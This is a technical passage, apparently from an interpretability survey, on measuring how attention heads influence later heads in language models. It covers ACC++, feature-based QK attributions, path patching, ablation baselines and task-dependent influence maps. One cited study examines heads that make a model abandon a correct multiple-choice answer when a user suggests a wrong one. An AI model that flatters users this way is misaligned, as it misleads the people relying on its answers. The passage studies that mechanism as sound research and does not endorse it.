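*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) defines a signal by whether the target would stop attending without it, which neither the noise rule nor the 70% rule checks. Its method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for the smallest set of components and the smallest set of directions such that the target would not have attended to the token if those components had not written along those directions.

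Softmax makes this hard to calculate because it does not split into a separate contribution from each component. Franco and Crovella instead use relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Relative attention is linear, so it can be split by component. It is positive whenever the token gets more than an even share of the attention. Removing contributions until relative attention reaches zero therefore leaves the token with an even share or less.

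The substitute often removes more contributions than necessary. Suppose four tokens have scores of 2, 4, −4 and −4. The first token's attention weight is 0.12, well below an even share of 0.25, but its relative attention is still 3.3. ACC would therefore keep removing contributions, and each one removed would become an edge in the graph.

ACC++, which Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced, tests the actual attention weight instead. It works as follows:

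1. Choose a target head and two positions, $i$ and $j$, such that the head attends from $i$ to $j$. Choose whether to search for signals in the query or in the keys.
2. Split the stream on that side into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each of the target's singular directions for that side. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, so a layer-9 head in GPT-2 small has more than 7,000 candidates per side.
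4. Calculate what each candidate adds to the score of every token the target could attend to, and rank the candidates by integrated gradients.
5. Remove candidates from the top of the ranking, recomputing the softmax each time, until the attention weight on $j$ falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signal, and each becomes an edge from the component that wrote it.
6. Treat each source head found this way as a new target, at the position where it wrote, and repeat.

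The trace starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. Removing a candidate component on the key side means removing what it writes along the traced direction at *every* position the target head could attend to, because the other tokens compete with token $j$ for attention.

Integrated gradients deals with saturation. If a candidate adds $c_m$ to the score of token $m$, its attribution for the attention on token $j$ is

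$$\mathrm{IG} = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\left(c_j - \sum_m p_m(t)\, c_m\right) dt$$

where $p(t)$ is the attention pattern with all scores multiplied by $t$. The integrand is the earlier formula for small contributions. The integral adds up its value along a path from uniform attention at $t = 0$ to the actual pattern at $t = 1$.

Suppose a target can attend to two tokens with scores of 6 and 0, and one candidate supplies the entire score of 6. The first token's attention weight is 0.998. An ordinary gradient gives the candidate a credit of only 0.015, because the weight barely changes with the score at that point. Integrated gradients gives it 0.498, the full difference between the actual weight and the 0.5 of an even split.

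The threshold in step 5 is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the target could attend to. For IOI, Franco and colleagues set $k$ to 2.5, so with 15 tokens the weight has to fall below 0.17. They chose this value based on where unusually large attention weights separate from the near-uniform ones. A lower value would give larger graphs. They calculate the ranking only once, so the search finds a small set of signals but not necessarily the smallest.

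### Rotary position embeddings

For models with rotary position embeddings, ACC used a separate QK matrix for each distance between two tokens. ACC++ moves the rotation out of the QK matrix and into the stream vectors, so it needs only one SVD per head.

If $R_i$ is the rotation that the model applies to the query at position $i$, define

$$M_i = W_Q^{+} R_i W_Q$$

where $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which turns a query back into a stream vector that would produce it. Then $W_Q M_i x_i = R_i W_Q x_i$, so feeding $M_i x_i$ to the unrotated head gives the same query as the real head computes from $x_i$. The same construction works for keys. Query and key biases become constant vectors added to the stream.

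This only works if the query and key matrices can be inverted without large numerical errors, which Franco and colleagues confirmed for the models they used. However, the same vector now aligns with different singular directions depending on its position in the text, so two heads that write it at different positions may appear to use different signals.

### Size and quality of the graphs

Testing the actual attention weight makes the graphs much smaller. For IOI, the average graph shrinks from 639 edges with ACC to 154 with ACC++ in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. Most signals use a single direction. Tracing one prompt takes 5 to 10 seconds on ordinary processors for GPT-2 small and about a minute on a data-centre graphics card for Gemma-2 2B.

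Franco and colleagues compared the graphs with published circuits for IOI and two other tasks. ACC++ recovered these circuits about as well as ACC and patching-based methods did. The published IOI circuit is itself incomplete, so this comparison can help identify a bad method but gives only limited evidence that a method is good.

They also tested whether the signals have a recognizable meaning. For each signal, they searched a large set of texts for the 40 token pairs that matched it most strongly. One language model wrote a short description of what the pairs had in common. A second model then saw 20 of these pairs mixed with 20 random ones and judged which fitted the description. A signal counted as interpretable if the second model accepted the matching pairs significantly more often than the random ones.

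The share of interpretable signals was 63%, 50% or 31%, depending on the model (GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m or Gemma-2 2B). The test is lenient, since a vague description can pass if it fits the real pairs somewhat better than random text. Still, some descriptions are quite specific. On one prompt, L8H6 sends L9H9 a signal described as the second element in a parallel pair or sequence. The text that matches this description includes computer code in which "A2" follows "A1".

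### How the graph changes with wording and language

With a graph for each prompt, researchers can check whether the model always solves a task the same way. Franco and colleagues traced 3,000 IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. They compared the graphs in pairs by the share of edges and singular directions in common, then grouped similar graphs.

In GPT-2 small, the graphs form two clear groups according to which name comes first. In Pythia-160m, the wording matters more. For example, when the prompt contains an extra "to", as in "commuting to the station", Pythia-160m uses one of its heads a second time to mark the "to" that introduces the recipient. In Gemma-2 2B, neither name order nor wording separates the graphs cleanly.

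The name mover L9H9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's groups, but the signals entering its query have roughly opposite directions in the two. When the right answer is the second name, four heads mark that name as the second item in a pair, and L8H6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". When the right answer is the first name, L9H9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that L8H10 can steer L9H9 away from either name. Averaging over both orders could make such a connection look weak even if it is strong on every prompt.

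Language has a similar effect. mGPT, a multilingual model, uses mostly the same heads and MLPs for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The graphs group first by name order and then by language, so some signals between heads seem to work across languages, while others are specific to one.

The graphs also differ more when the languages are less closely related. Their average difference correlates with syntactic distance (r = 0.83) and with distance in the language family tree (r = 0.88), and the correlations for Gemma-2 2B are nearly as high. But four languages make only six pairs, and in Gemma-2 2B four other measures of linguistic distance did not correlate significantly with the difference.

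### What removing a signal proves

By construction, subtracting an ACC++ signal from the target's input, with everything else unchanged, stops the target from attending to the token. A contribution score alone cannot show this. However, a signal can include sources that are not individually necessary. If either of two sources is enough to keep the target attending to the token, the search has to remove both, and both become edges, even though removing only one would not stop the attention.

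A change in a head's attention does not necessarily change the model's answer. In their 2024 experiments, Franco and Crovella removed signals at the input of the name mover L9H6. Its attention scores fell, as expected, but the model's preference for the correct name grew. L9H6 was an exception, since removing a signal usually made the answer worse and doubling it made the answer better. The interventions were small, with a cosine similarity generally above 0.999 between the stream vectors before and after a change at one target.

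For ACC++, removing the signals also changed performance on IOI far more than removing random ones did. This is good evidence that the signals as a group matter for the task. For an individual edge, we can firmly conclude only that the signal affects the target head's attention.

### Turning backward traces into a forward map

All these traces start from a result and look for its causes. To find which later heads respond to a chosen source head, one can combine the graphs from many prompts:

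1. Collect every edge that leaves the source, and group the edges by target head and by whether they enter its query or its keys.
2. For each target, count the prompts with such an edge.
3. Divide by the number of prompts in which the trace reached that target at all.

The last step can change the ranking. Suppose a source has an edge to one target in 80 of 100 prompts and to another in 40. If the trace reached the first target in all 100 prompts but the second in only those 40, the second relies on the source more consistently (100% of the time, compared with 80%). The raw count instead measures how often the connection was on a path to the answer.

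Franco and Crovella accumulated edges over 256 prompts in this way, but without the division. Their graph shows, for instance, that L2H8, which is not in the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues described, attends to the verb and feeds both L4H11 and L8H6.

Franco and Crovella also tested the outgoing edges of two first-layer heads, L0H9 and L0H11, all at once. Removing the signals from either head's output hurt performance considerably, and removing them from both hurt it more. Removing the same signals only at the inputs of the traced targets did less damage. They attribute the difference to redundant paths. It may also mean that the signals reach heads the trace left out, in which case a forward map built from these edges would understate the influence of both L0H9 and L0H11.

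The most important gap in such a map is the value channel, because the traces explain only why a head attends where it does. The induction heads feed into the values of the S-inhibition heads, but the map includes an edge between them only if the induction heads' writes also help the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". The traces also stop at MLPs, so they miss any source head that influences a target by changing what an MLP writes.

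A target can also be absent because the trace never reached it. The source may strongly affect a head that has nothing to do with the chosen answer, or it may make a head stop attending to anything useful. Such heads tend to attend to the first token instead, and the 2024 traces did not cover these cases. ACC later found signals that control this behaviour.

One could close part of this gap by running the search on every later head and every token it attends to strongly, without starting from an answer. L4H11 has 84 possible target heads. The value channel would still need a separate measure.

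### Learned features as the units

Singular directions come directly from the weights, but many have no clear meaning. Researchers at Anthropic instead use learned features. They train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each stream vector as a sum of a few active features plus an error. Each feature is a direction in the stream and is ideally active only for one recognizable concept.

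Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use these features to split attention scores. If feature $a$ is active with strength $f_a$ at position $i$, and feature $b$ with strength $g_b$ at position $j$, the pair contributes

$$f_a\, g_b\; d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_b$$

to the score (before scaling), where $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the directions of the two features. These contributions are called QK attributions. Together with the terms for biases and errors, they add up to the whole score.

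The purpose was to complete Anthropic's attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other on one prompt. The original graphs held attention patterns fixed and summed the effects of all heads, so an edge did not show which head had carried it or why that head had attended there. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about visiting "Aunt Sally", then completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which showed only that the model copied the name.

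Assigning an edge to particular heads is difficult if its two features are several layers apart. With 12 heads per layer, and the option of bypassing each layer, there are already 13⁴ = 28,561 routes through four layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore put features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of heads. The part of the edge that a head carries is its head loading:

$$f_s\, f_t\, \left(d_t^{\top} W_{OV}\, d_s\right) A_{ij}$$

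Here $s$ is the earlier feature, at position $j$, and $t$ is the later one, at position $i$. However, edges through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may apply only to the prompt being analyzed.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, one group of heads moves information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally", like the previous-token head in an induction circuit. Later heads then find that token partly through a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues made the model switch to generic aunt names by suppressing this feature in the keys of selected heads, which took roughly 3–10% of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, probably because those heads otherwise compensate.

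An edge's effect can also depend on which head carries it. When the model judges whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads carries information from "banana" to a feature for plausible properties. If the prompt has "red" instead, a different set carries it to a feature for statements that do not fit. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no.

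QK attributions explain scores one pair of tokens at a time, so a researcher still has to look by hand for important competition between tokens. The error terms can also hide a connection. In a multiple-choice example, they prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing how the model had identified the correct answer.

Using features also makes it less direct to trace what one source head influences. In ACC++, every candidate belongs to a known component, but a feature in the residual stream can combine writes from many components. One would first have to find the features for which the source head has high head loadings, then check which later heads use those features in their attention scores.

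*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) traced one connection between heads using an interactive tool for studying attention heads. The head under investigation, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, tends to link places that do not belong together. In sentences that listed four cities from one country and one foreign city, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time.

In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". The QK attributions showed that a feature for Ivory Coast in the query had matched a feature for Zambia at "a". To find out how information about Zambia had reached "a", Luger and colleagues looked for earlier heads that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They found one that wrote the same Zambian features at "a". The two heads were therefore connected through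 the key channel, a link one could not have found from the words alone.

Luger and colleagues confirmed part of this account by changing the text. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries, it mostly stayed well above 0.08, with a median of 0.27. These tests support the role of the query, but they do not report removing the earlier head's output to see whether the later head stopped attending to "a".

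## Changing a source head and measuring which later heads respond

To find out what a target head would do without a source head, a researcher has to change the source's output and measure how the target responds. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) separates methods that only observe a network from methods that intervene on it. Interventions give the most direct evidence that one head influences another, but their results depend on several choices.

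### Path patching step by step

Path patching needs two prompts of the same length, a clean one and an altered one that lacks the information of interest. For IOI, the altered prompt can be the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. Measuring the effect of one source on one target then takes four steps.

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every component.
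2. Run the clean prompt again, but give the source its output from the altered prompt. Hold every other component before the target at its stored clean output.
3. Let the target compute its query, key or value from the changed stream, and record its new attention pattern and output.
4. Optionally, run the clean prompt once more with the target's new activation inserted and everything after it free to respond. Record the change in the answer.

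If $w_i$ is the source's write on the clean prompt and $w'_i$ its write on the altered one, the target receives

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + (w'_i - w_i).$$

Steps 2 and 3 therefore do not require running the layers in between. One can add $w'_i - w_i$ to the stored stream, recompute the normalization and apply the target's weights, using the same difference for every later head. Step 4 takes more compute because each combination of target and channel needs a separate run. L4H11 has 84 possible targets, which makes 252 runs per prompt. Testing all the source–target pairs in GPT-2 small would take 28,512 runs per prompt, so researchers often approximate the results with gradients.

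Leaving out the freezing in step 2 gives the total effect. Every component between source and target can then change its output too:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + (w'_i - w_i) + \sum_{c\ \text{between}} \left(\Delta'_c(i) - \Delta_c(i)\right)$$

Suppose changing the source head's output directly lowers the target's score for some token by 2, and also stops an intermediate head from adding 3 to that score. The direct effect is −2 and the total effect is −5. If the intermediate head instead adds 2 more than before, the total effect is zero.

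The version that Wang and colleagues used freezes heads but not MLPs, so it falls between the two. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes the method into a formal way to state and test claims about which parts of a network produce a behaviour. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares language models trained in different languages, cautions that path patching alone only identifies which heads are important. Explaining what those heads do takes other experiments.

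One can also do the reverse and insert the source's clean output into a run on the altered prompt. The two directions can give very different results. If either of two sources is enough to make the target respond, removing one from the clean run changes nothing, but restoring one in the altered run brings back the whole response. If the target responds only when both sources are present, removing one eliminates the response and restoring one has no effect.

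### Choosing the replacement

The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is an arbitrary value. A head's output usually has a part that is the same on every prompt, and later components may rely on it as a constant. Setting the output to zero removes this part along with the information that varies between prompts. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results.

"Interpretability in the Wild" removes heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes only what varies between prompts. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name was repeated. The paper therefore averages over sentences with three unrelated names. It averages within each sentence template so that a given position always has the same grammatical role.

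Setting the source head's output to zero can rank two target heads differently from replacing it with its mean. Suppose the source writes 10 on this prompt and 9 on average along the direction that target A reads, and 2 on this prompt and −2 on average along the direction that target B reads. Setting the source to zero changes A's input by 10 and B's by 2, while replacing it with its mean changes A's input by 1 and B's by 4.

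The third option is to replace the source head's output with its output on another prompt, which isolates the effect of whatever differs between the two prompts. Wang and colleagues used this for path patching. It gives the most specific result, but anything the prompts have in common stays in place and so appears to have no effect.

An altered input also has to resemble the model's usual inputs. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer with about 1.3 million parameters that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, by whether a top quark produced them. When they added random noise to jets, the model classified them as ordinary background with high confidence at every noise level they tried. Patching results from such a run describe a model in an unusual state. Swapping in particles from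 another real jet avoided the problem.

### Choosing the channel

Step 3 can send the altered write into the target's query, key or value alone and leave the other two at their clean values. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, compared these channels in a model with two layers of one head each, no MLPs and no normalization. The model's only task is a symbolic version of IOI, in which each prompt is little more than a sequence of three names. There is nothing between the two heads, so the direct and total effects are the same.

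Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from one of the second head's inputs at a time.

| Channel without the first head's output | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query | about 100% |
| Value | about 93.33% |
| Key | about 26.67% |

With six names there are only 60 possible sequences, so if the model starts at perfect accuracy, these drops correspond to 60, 56 and 16 sequences. The drops add up to far more than 100%, so they are not separate portions of a total effect. The second head needs both its query and its value, and losing either makes it fail.

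The near-zero accuracy in the query result is odd, because a model that had only lost the information about which name was repeated could still pick one of the two at random and be right about half the time. This suggests that the subtraction actively misdirects the second head. The subtraction amounts to setting the source to zero in that channel, so the missing constant part could be the reason. Replacing the source's output with its mean would help to test this.

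### Tracing the indirect-object circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues traced backward from the answer in GPT-2 small. At each stage, they took each earlier head as a source, patched it into a chosen set of targets, and looked for large changes in the average logit difference.

| Route | Position of the source's write | Heads with a notable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Source to logits | final "to" | L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 (patching lowers the logit difference); L10H7 and L11H10 (patching raises it) |
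| Source to the name movers' queries | final "to" | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 |
| Source to the S-inhibition heads' values | second "John" | L0H1, L3H0, L5H5, L6H9 |
| Source to the induction heads' keys | "went" | L2H2, L4H11 |

They then tested what the heads do at each stage. For the name movers, they computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two heads that lower the logit difference write against the name they attend to. When the sign of their output was flipped, the name was in the top five in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

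For the second stage, they patched all four S-inhibition heads into the name movers' queries at once and measured the name movers' attention. The name movers normally give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average, but after patching, some of that attention moved to the first "John". This measures how the target heads themselves respond, whereas the table shows changes in the answer.

The third stage tested what the duplicate-token and induction heads send to the S-inhibition heads. Replacing their outputs with ones from sentences with altered position information lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Replacing them with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore send position information and almost nothing about the name. The weaker name signal in the S-inhibition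 heads' output must come from somewhere else, probably from the "John" token that the S-inhibition heads attend to.

Wang and colleagues patched only the queries of the name movers, leaving the keys and values untested. They reasoned that the values only carry the names, and that the key at "Mary" could hold little information about the task because it comes so early in the sentence. For the S-inhibition heads, they patched the queries, keys and values. The values mattered most, and no head had a significant direct effect through the queries.

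"Interpretability in the Wild" patched into several targets together, so a large effect of L8H6 on the name movers' queries does not show which of the three name movers responded most. To map which later heads respond to a source head, one would keep the source fixed and patch it into one later head at a time.

If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit implies, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead. This supports the general logic of the circuit, but not any particular connection in it.

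### Measuring the answer or the target

Path patching that measures the effect on the model's answer finds connections that matter for a task. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, used it to score pairs of heads in four models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters. The models solve puzzles made of facts and if–then rules, and write out each step of the deduction.

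An altered prompt changes, for instance, one of the facts that the next step uses. To score a pair, Nguyen and colleagues run the clean prompt with the source's output from the altered prompt, and record the target's output. They then insert only the target's changed output into a second clean run:

$$S_{\text{source} \to \text{target}} = P(\text{token} \mid \text{changed target output}) - P(\text{token} \mid \text{clean})$$

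where $P$ is the probability of the correct token at the step under study. A negative score means that the connection normally supports the right step. They describe no freezing between the two heads, so the target's change is a total effect of the source. The second run then counts only the part of the source's influence that passes through this target.

The paper computes these scores for the five heads with the largest effects on the answer in each role, such as reading a rule or choosing a premise. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, L11H12 and L12H3 pass information about the conditions of rules to L19H12. The paper also lists a connection from L12H12 to L11H4, which must be a mistake, since a head cannot influence an earlier layer.

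As a check, they set the selected heads for all roles, about 3% of the total, to zero. The share of correct reasoning steps fell from about 65% in Qwen3-8B and 50% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to almost zero. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. This confirms that the selected heads matter, but it doesn't show that their connections do, because removing an essential head could do the same damage whatever its connections. Removing all the selected heads also hurt performance on general-knowledge questions more than removing random heads did, so they are not used only for deduction.

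Rai and Ganguly instead measured the target head's response directly. They ran the classifier on an altered jet, replaced the source head's output with its output on the original jet, and measured the length of the resulting change in the target's output vector. Of the 16 particle-attention heads, they tested the six whose removal hurt the classifier most. The last column of the table gives each head's effect on the answer.

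| Source | L1H0 | L1H1 | L1H3 | L3H3 | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 1.19 | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.35 | +4.25 |
| L0H2 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | −1.92 |
| L1H0 | – | – | – | 0.75 | −1.13 |
| L1H1 | – | – | – | 0.68 | −2.95 |
| L1H3 | – | – | – | 0.75 | −2.48 |
| L3H3 | – | – | – | – | +0.71 |

Rai and Ganguly conclude that L0H1 is the main source, that the layer-1 heads relay its signal, and that L3H3 reads it out. The matrix is weaker evidence for this than it looks because no other components were frozen. The 1.35 effect of L0H1 on L3H3 therefore includes whatever the layer-1 heads pass on, and the matrix doesn't show how much of it is direct.

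The scores also vary more between sources than between targets. L0H2, for example, changes all four of its targets by 0.85 to 0.90. Much of each score may reflect how much the source's output differs between the two runs, so the scores are weak evidence of which target responds most.

The negative entries in the last column are easy to misread as heads that work against the right answer. Each entry is a recovery score,

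$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}}$$

where LD is the average logit difference between "top quark" and "background". A score of 1 means that the patch fully restores the clean value. But here the clean average was 0.021 and the altered average was 0.089, so the denominator is −0.068. Its sign turns every increase in the logit difference into a negative score, and its small size inflates all the scores. The −2.95 for L1H1 is an increase of only 0.20, and the +4.25 for L0H1 is a decrease of 0.29. For comparison, the model's logit difference near the end of the network averages about +3.7 for top-quark jets and −2.5 for the rest.

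The sign of a head's recovery score does not show how important the head is either. Setting L1H3 to zero lowers the logit difference on top-quark jets by 1.47, and setting L0H1 to zero lowers it by 1.49, although their recovery scores have opposite signs. Permuting whole jets instead of swapping their particles gave the same signs for all six heads, but the denominator is small and negative in that test too, so the result does not establish what the signs mean.

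A large change in a target head may hardly affect the answer. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) give the clearest example in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. They gave the model Gemma-2-9B three numbered facts, each about whether a connection in a small graph is present, and asked about Fact 1. They then added a fixed vector to the stream before layer 12. This vector was the average difference between activations on prompts that ask about Fact 2 and prompts that ask about Fact 1. The model then answered the question about Fact 2, although the prompt still asked about Fact 1. The edit, or its reverse, switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts call for different answers.

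L32H7 switched almost completely from depending on Fact 1 to depending on Fact 2. Before the edit, changing Fact 1 moved its output by a mean squared distance of 16.4, and changing Fact 2 moved it by 0.2. After the edit, the figures were 0.1 and 16.7. Fact 2's share of the head's total response to the three facts rose by 97.1 percentage points.

Mohapatra and Bassett then restored L32H7's original output and left the rest of the edited run unchanged. After subtracting the effect of random changes, they found that this moved the answer back by only 0.288 logits, or 1.61% of the 17.96 logits by which the edit had shifted it. Other heads may carry the same information, or later components may make little use of L32H7's output. In either case, L32H7 could be left out of a ranking of targets by their effect on the answer, even though it would be near the top of a ranking by how much they change.

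### Closing a suspected route

Path patching holds everything fixed except one route. Another test fixes only a component suspected of relaying the source head's effect and lets everything else change. If the effect disappears, it must have passed through that component.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used this test on heads that make a model give up a correct multiple-choice answer when the user suggests a wrong one. They call a head a reader if it attends most to the letter of the suggested option, and a writer if it strongly affects the answer but attends mostly to other tokens. They suspected that readers pass the suggestion on to writers.

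One experiment used 76 questions on which a suggestion had changed Gemma-2-2b's answer from right to wrong. The outputs of three early readers were restored to the values they had without the suggestion, and the answers that became correct again were counted. This test was then repeated with the three writers frozen at the values they had with the suggestion. Both tests were also repeated with three random heads from the same range of layers.

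| Heads restored | Answers corrected, writers free | Answers corrected, writers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers (L13H2, L13H6, L14H2) | 17 of 76 | 1 of 76 |
| Three random heads | 10 of 76 | 3 of 76 |

Freezing the writers removed 16 of the 17 corrections from the readers, but it also removed seven of the ten from the random heads (second row). The writers appear to be a bottleneck for information from many earlier heads, so Gupta and colleagues conclude that the route is not specific to the readers. The readers could still depend on the writers somewhat more than other heads do, since the experiment used only one random set and the counts are small.

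The results also show that an attention pattern can reveal little about a head's influence. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the reader heads attended to the suggested letter, but restoring any single one of them corrected almost no answers.

### Influence that changes with the task

Each of these measurements gives a number for a particular set of prompts. Mohapatra and Bassett tested how much that number changes when the model has to use the same information for a different task. Their prompts list which of the connections A→B, B→C and A→C are present in a graph. The instruction is either to report whether both A→B and B→C are present (*Compose path*) or to report whether A→C is present (*Read direct edge*). The two prompts are otherwise identical.

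In each of five models, they chose three attention heads at increasing depth, H1 to H3, and one later point in the residual stream. They selected heads whose removal affected the answer, so these are not typical pairs. Instead of replacing a source's output, they shifted it slightly in both directions:

1. For each head, find a task direction, which is the average difference between its outputs under the two instructions. Remove the part of this direction that separates "true" answers from "false" ones.
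2. Measure how much the head's output varies along the direction over a set of reference prompts. One standard deviation is one unit.
3. At the final token, shift the source's output by plus two units in one run and by minus two units in another. Freeze nothing.
4. In both runs, record where each later head's output lies along its own task direction, in its own units.

The influence of source $i$ on target $j$ is the difference between the two recordings, divided by the four units between the shifts:

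$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{4}$$

An influence of −0.0145 means that moving the source from −2 to +2 units moves the target by 4 × −0.0145 = −0.058 units. The sign shows whether the target moves along its task direction or against it. The same unit applies to every target, so heads don't get high scores just because their outputs are large.

These are the averages for H1 in Falcon-H1-1.5B, where H1, H2 and H3 are L26H0, L40H4 and L48H4:

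| Influence of H1 on | *Compose path* | *Read direct edge* |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.00101 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| Later residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

When the instruction changes but the graph facts and weights stay the same, H1's influence on H2 nearly disappears and reverses sign, while its influence on H3 more than doubles. H2 responds more strongly than H3 on the first task, but on the second task H3's response is more than twenty times as large as H2's. All of these responses are small. H2 and H3 each change by at most a tenth of a unit for the full four-unit shift, and each average covers only 32 prompts.

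The score measures movement along only one direction, so a target can change considerably in other directions and still score zero. It also misses any response that is the same for both shifts. For example, if shifts of plus two and minus two units each move the target by 0.5, the difference is zero. Because nothing is frozen, a change in H1's influence on H3 could come from H3 itself or from anything in the 21 layers between them.

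The task affects these influences more in some models than in others. Mohapatra and Bassett treat the influences as a vector and measure the angle between the vectors for the two tasks. For the three head-to-head influences alone, the angle is 31° in Qwen3-14B, 13° in Llama-3.1-8B, 8.5° in Falcon-H1-7B and only 0.5° in Gemma-2-9B. The angle doesn't measure changes in overall strength, however. In Gemma, H2's influence on H3 is stronger under *Read direct edge*, but it probably outweighs the other two influences so much that increasing it barely turns the vector.

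They also report that influences change more between tasks than the same sites' importance for the answer, which they measure by replacing each site's activation with its mean. This holds in all four models when the later residual-stream site is included. But that site makes up at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance vector, so the angle can't change much. For the three heads alone, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

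Different instructions contain different words, so the change in influence could be a response to the wording. The experiment that switched Gemma from Fact 1 to Fact 2 makes this unlikely, because the written prompt stayed the same. In Gemma, the edit moved the measured influences closer to those normally found when the prompt asks about the other fact, reducing the squared distance between them by 93.2%. The same kind of edit reduced this distance by 76.7% in Qwen3-14B.

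A later head's response to a signal can also depend on the surrounding facts. Mohapatra and Bassett asked versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on graph questions whether two connections were both present. They then added the same vector, representing the presence of the first connection, to H2's output whether or not the second connection was present. When the second connection was present, the first determined the answer, and H3's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen as when the second was absent. In Gemma, though, the effect came from one of the two connections. For the other, it was slightly reversed after subtracting the effect of control vectors.

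### Predicting how a target will respond

If influence depends on the task, a map measured during one task should predict a target's behaviour during that task better than a general-purpose map. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this with linear response maps from H2 to H3. These maps predict H3's whole output vector instead of its position along one direction.

To build a map, they shift H2 by plus and minus two units along each of two directions. One direction stands for Fact 1 being present and the other for Fact 2 being present. For direction $k$, let $a_k$ be the difference in H2's output between the two shifts and $b_k$ the resulting difference in H3's output. The map is

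$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{b_k\, a_k^{\top}}{\lVert a_k \rVert^2}.$$

Each term converts the part of an H2 change that lies along $a_k$ into a proportional change along $b_k$. If $a_k$ has length 4 and $b_k$ has length 2, an H2 change of length 1 along $a_k$ becomes a predicted H3 change of length 0.5. The map averages the two terms, which works well if the two H2 directions are nearly the same. If they are perpendicular, the map predicts only half of H3's response to a shift along either one.

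Each prompt had two maps, one built from the normal run and one from the run with the edit that switches which fact the model reads. A separate change then replaced H2's output with its output on a prompt where one fact was different. The test multiplied the measured change in H2 by a map to predict H3's response, then compared the prediction with the actual response. The baseline was the average of the two maps, which does not depend on which task the model is performing.

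| Mean squared error | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Map for the current task | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Predicting no change in H3 | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |

Using the map for the current task reduces the error by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. The improvement comes almost entirely from Facts 1 and 2, the two facts requested in the instructions. After fine-tuning on graph questions, the reductions are 50.9% in Gemma and 2.2% in Qwen.

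The last row of the table shows that in Gemma, the right map removes 82% of the error from predicting no response, so H3 responds to H2 in a nearly linear way once the task is known. In Qwen, the right map removes only 19%. Knowing the task can hardly help there, because a linear map built from these two directions misses most of the response.

A single score per pair has the same weakness as the averaged map. The average of −0.0145 and 0.00101 is about −0.007, which doesn't match H1's influence on H2 in either task. If the two influences were equal and opposite, the average would be zero, and the map would omit a connection that the model uses in both tasks. This may happen even within one task. For example, Franco and colleagues found roughly opposite signals entering L9H9 for the two name orders. It is therefore safer to keep signed scores for each task and each kind of prompt within it,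 and to average only those that agree.

More detailed maps have a drawback, however. Mohapatra and Bassett measured each map on one prompt and then used it to predict the response on that same prompt. They leave open whether a map from one prompt would work on another.

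## Estimating every connection at once with gradients

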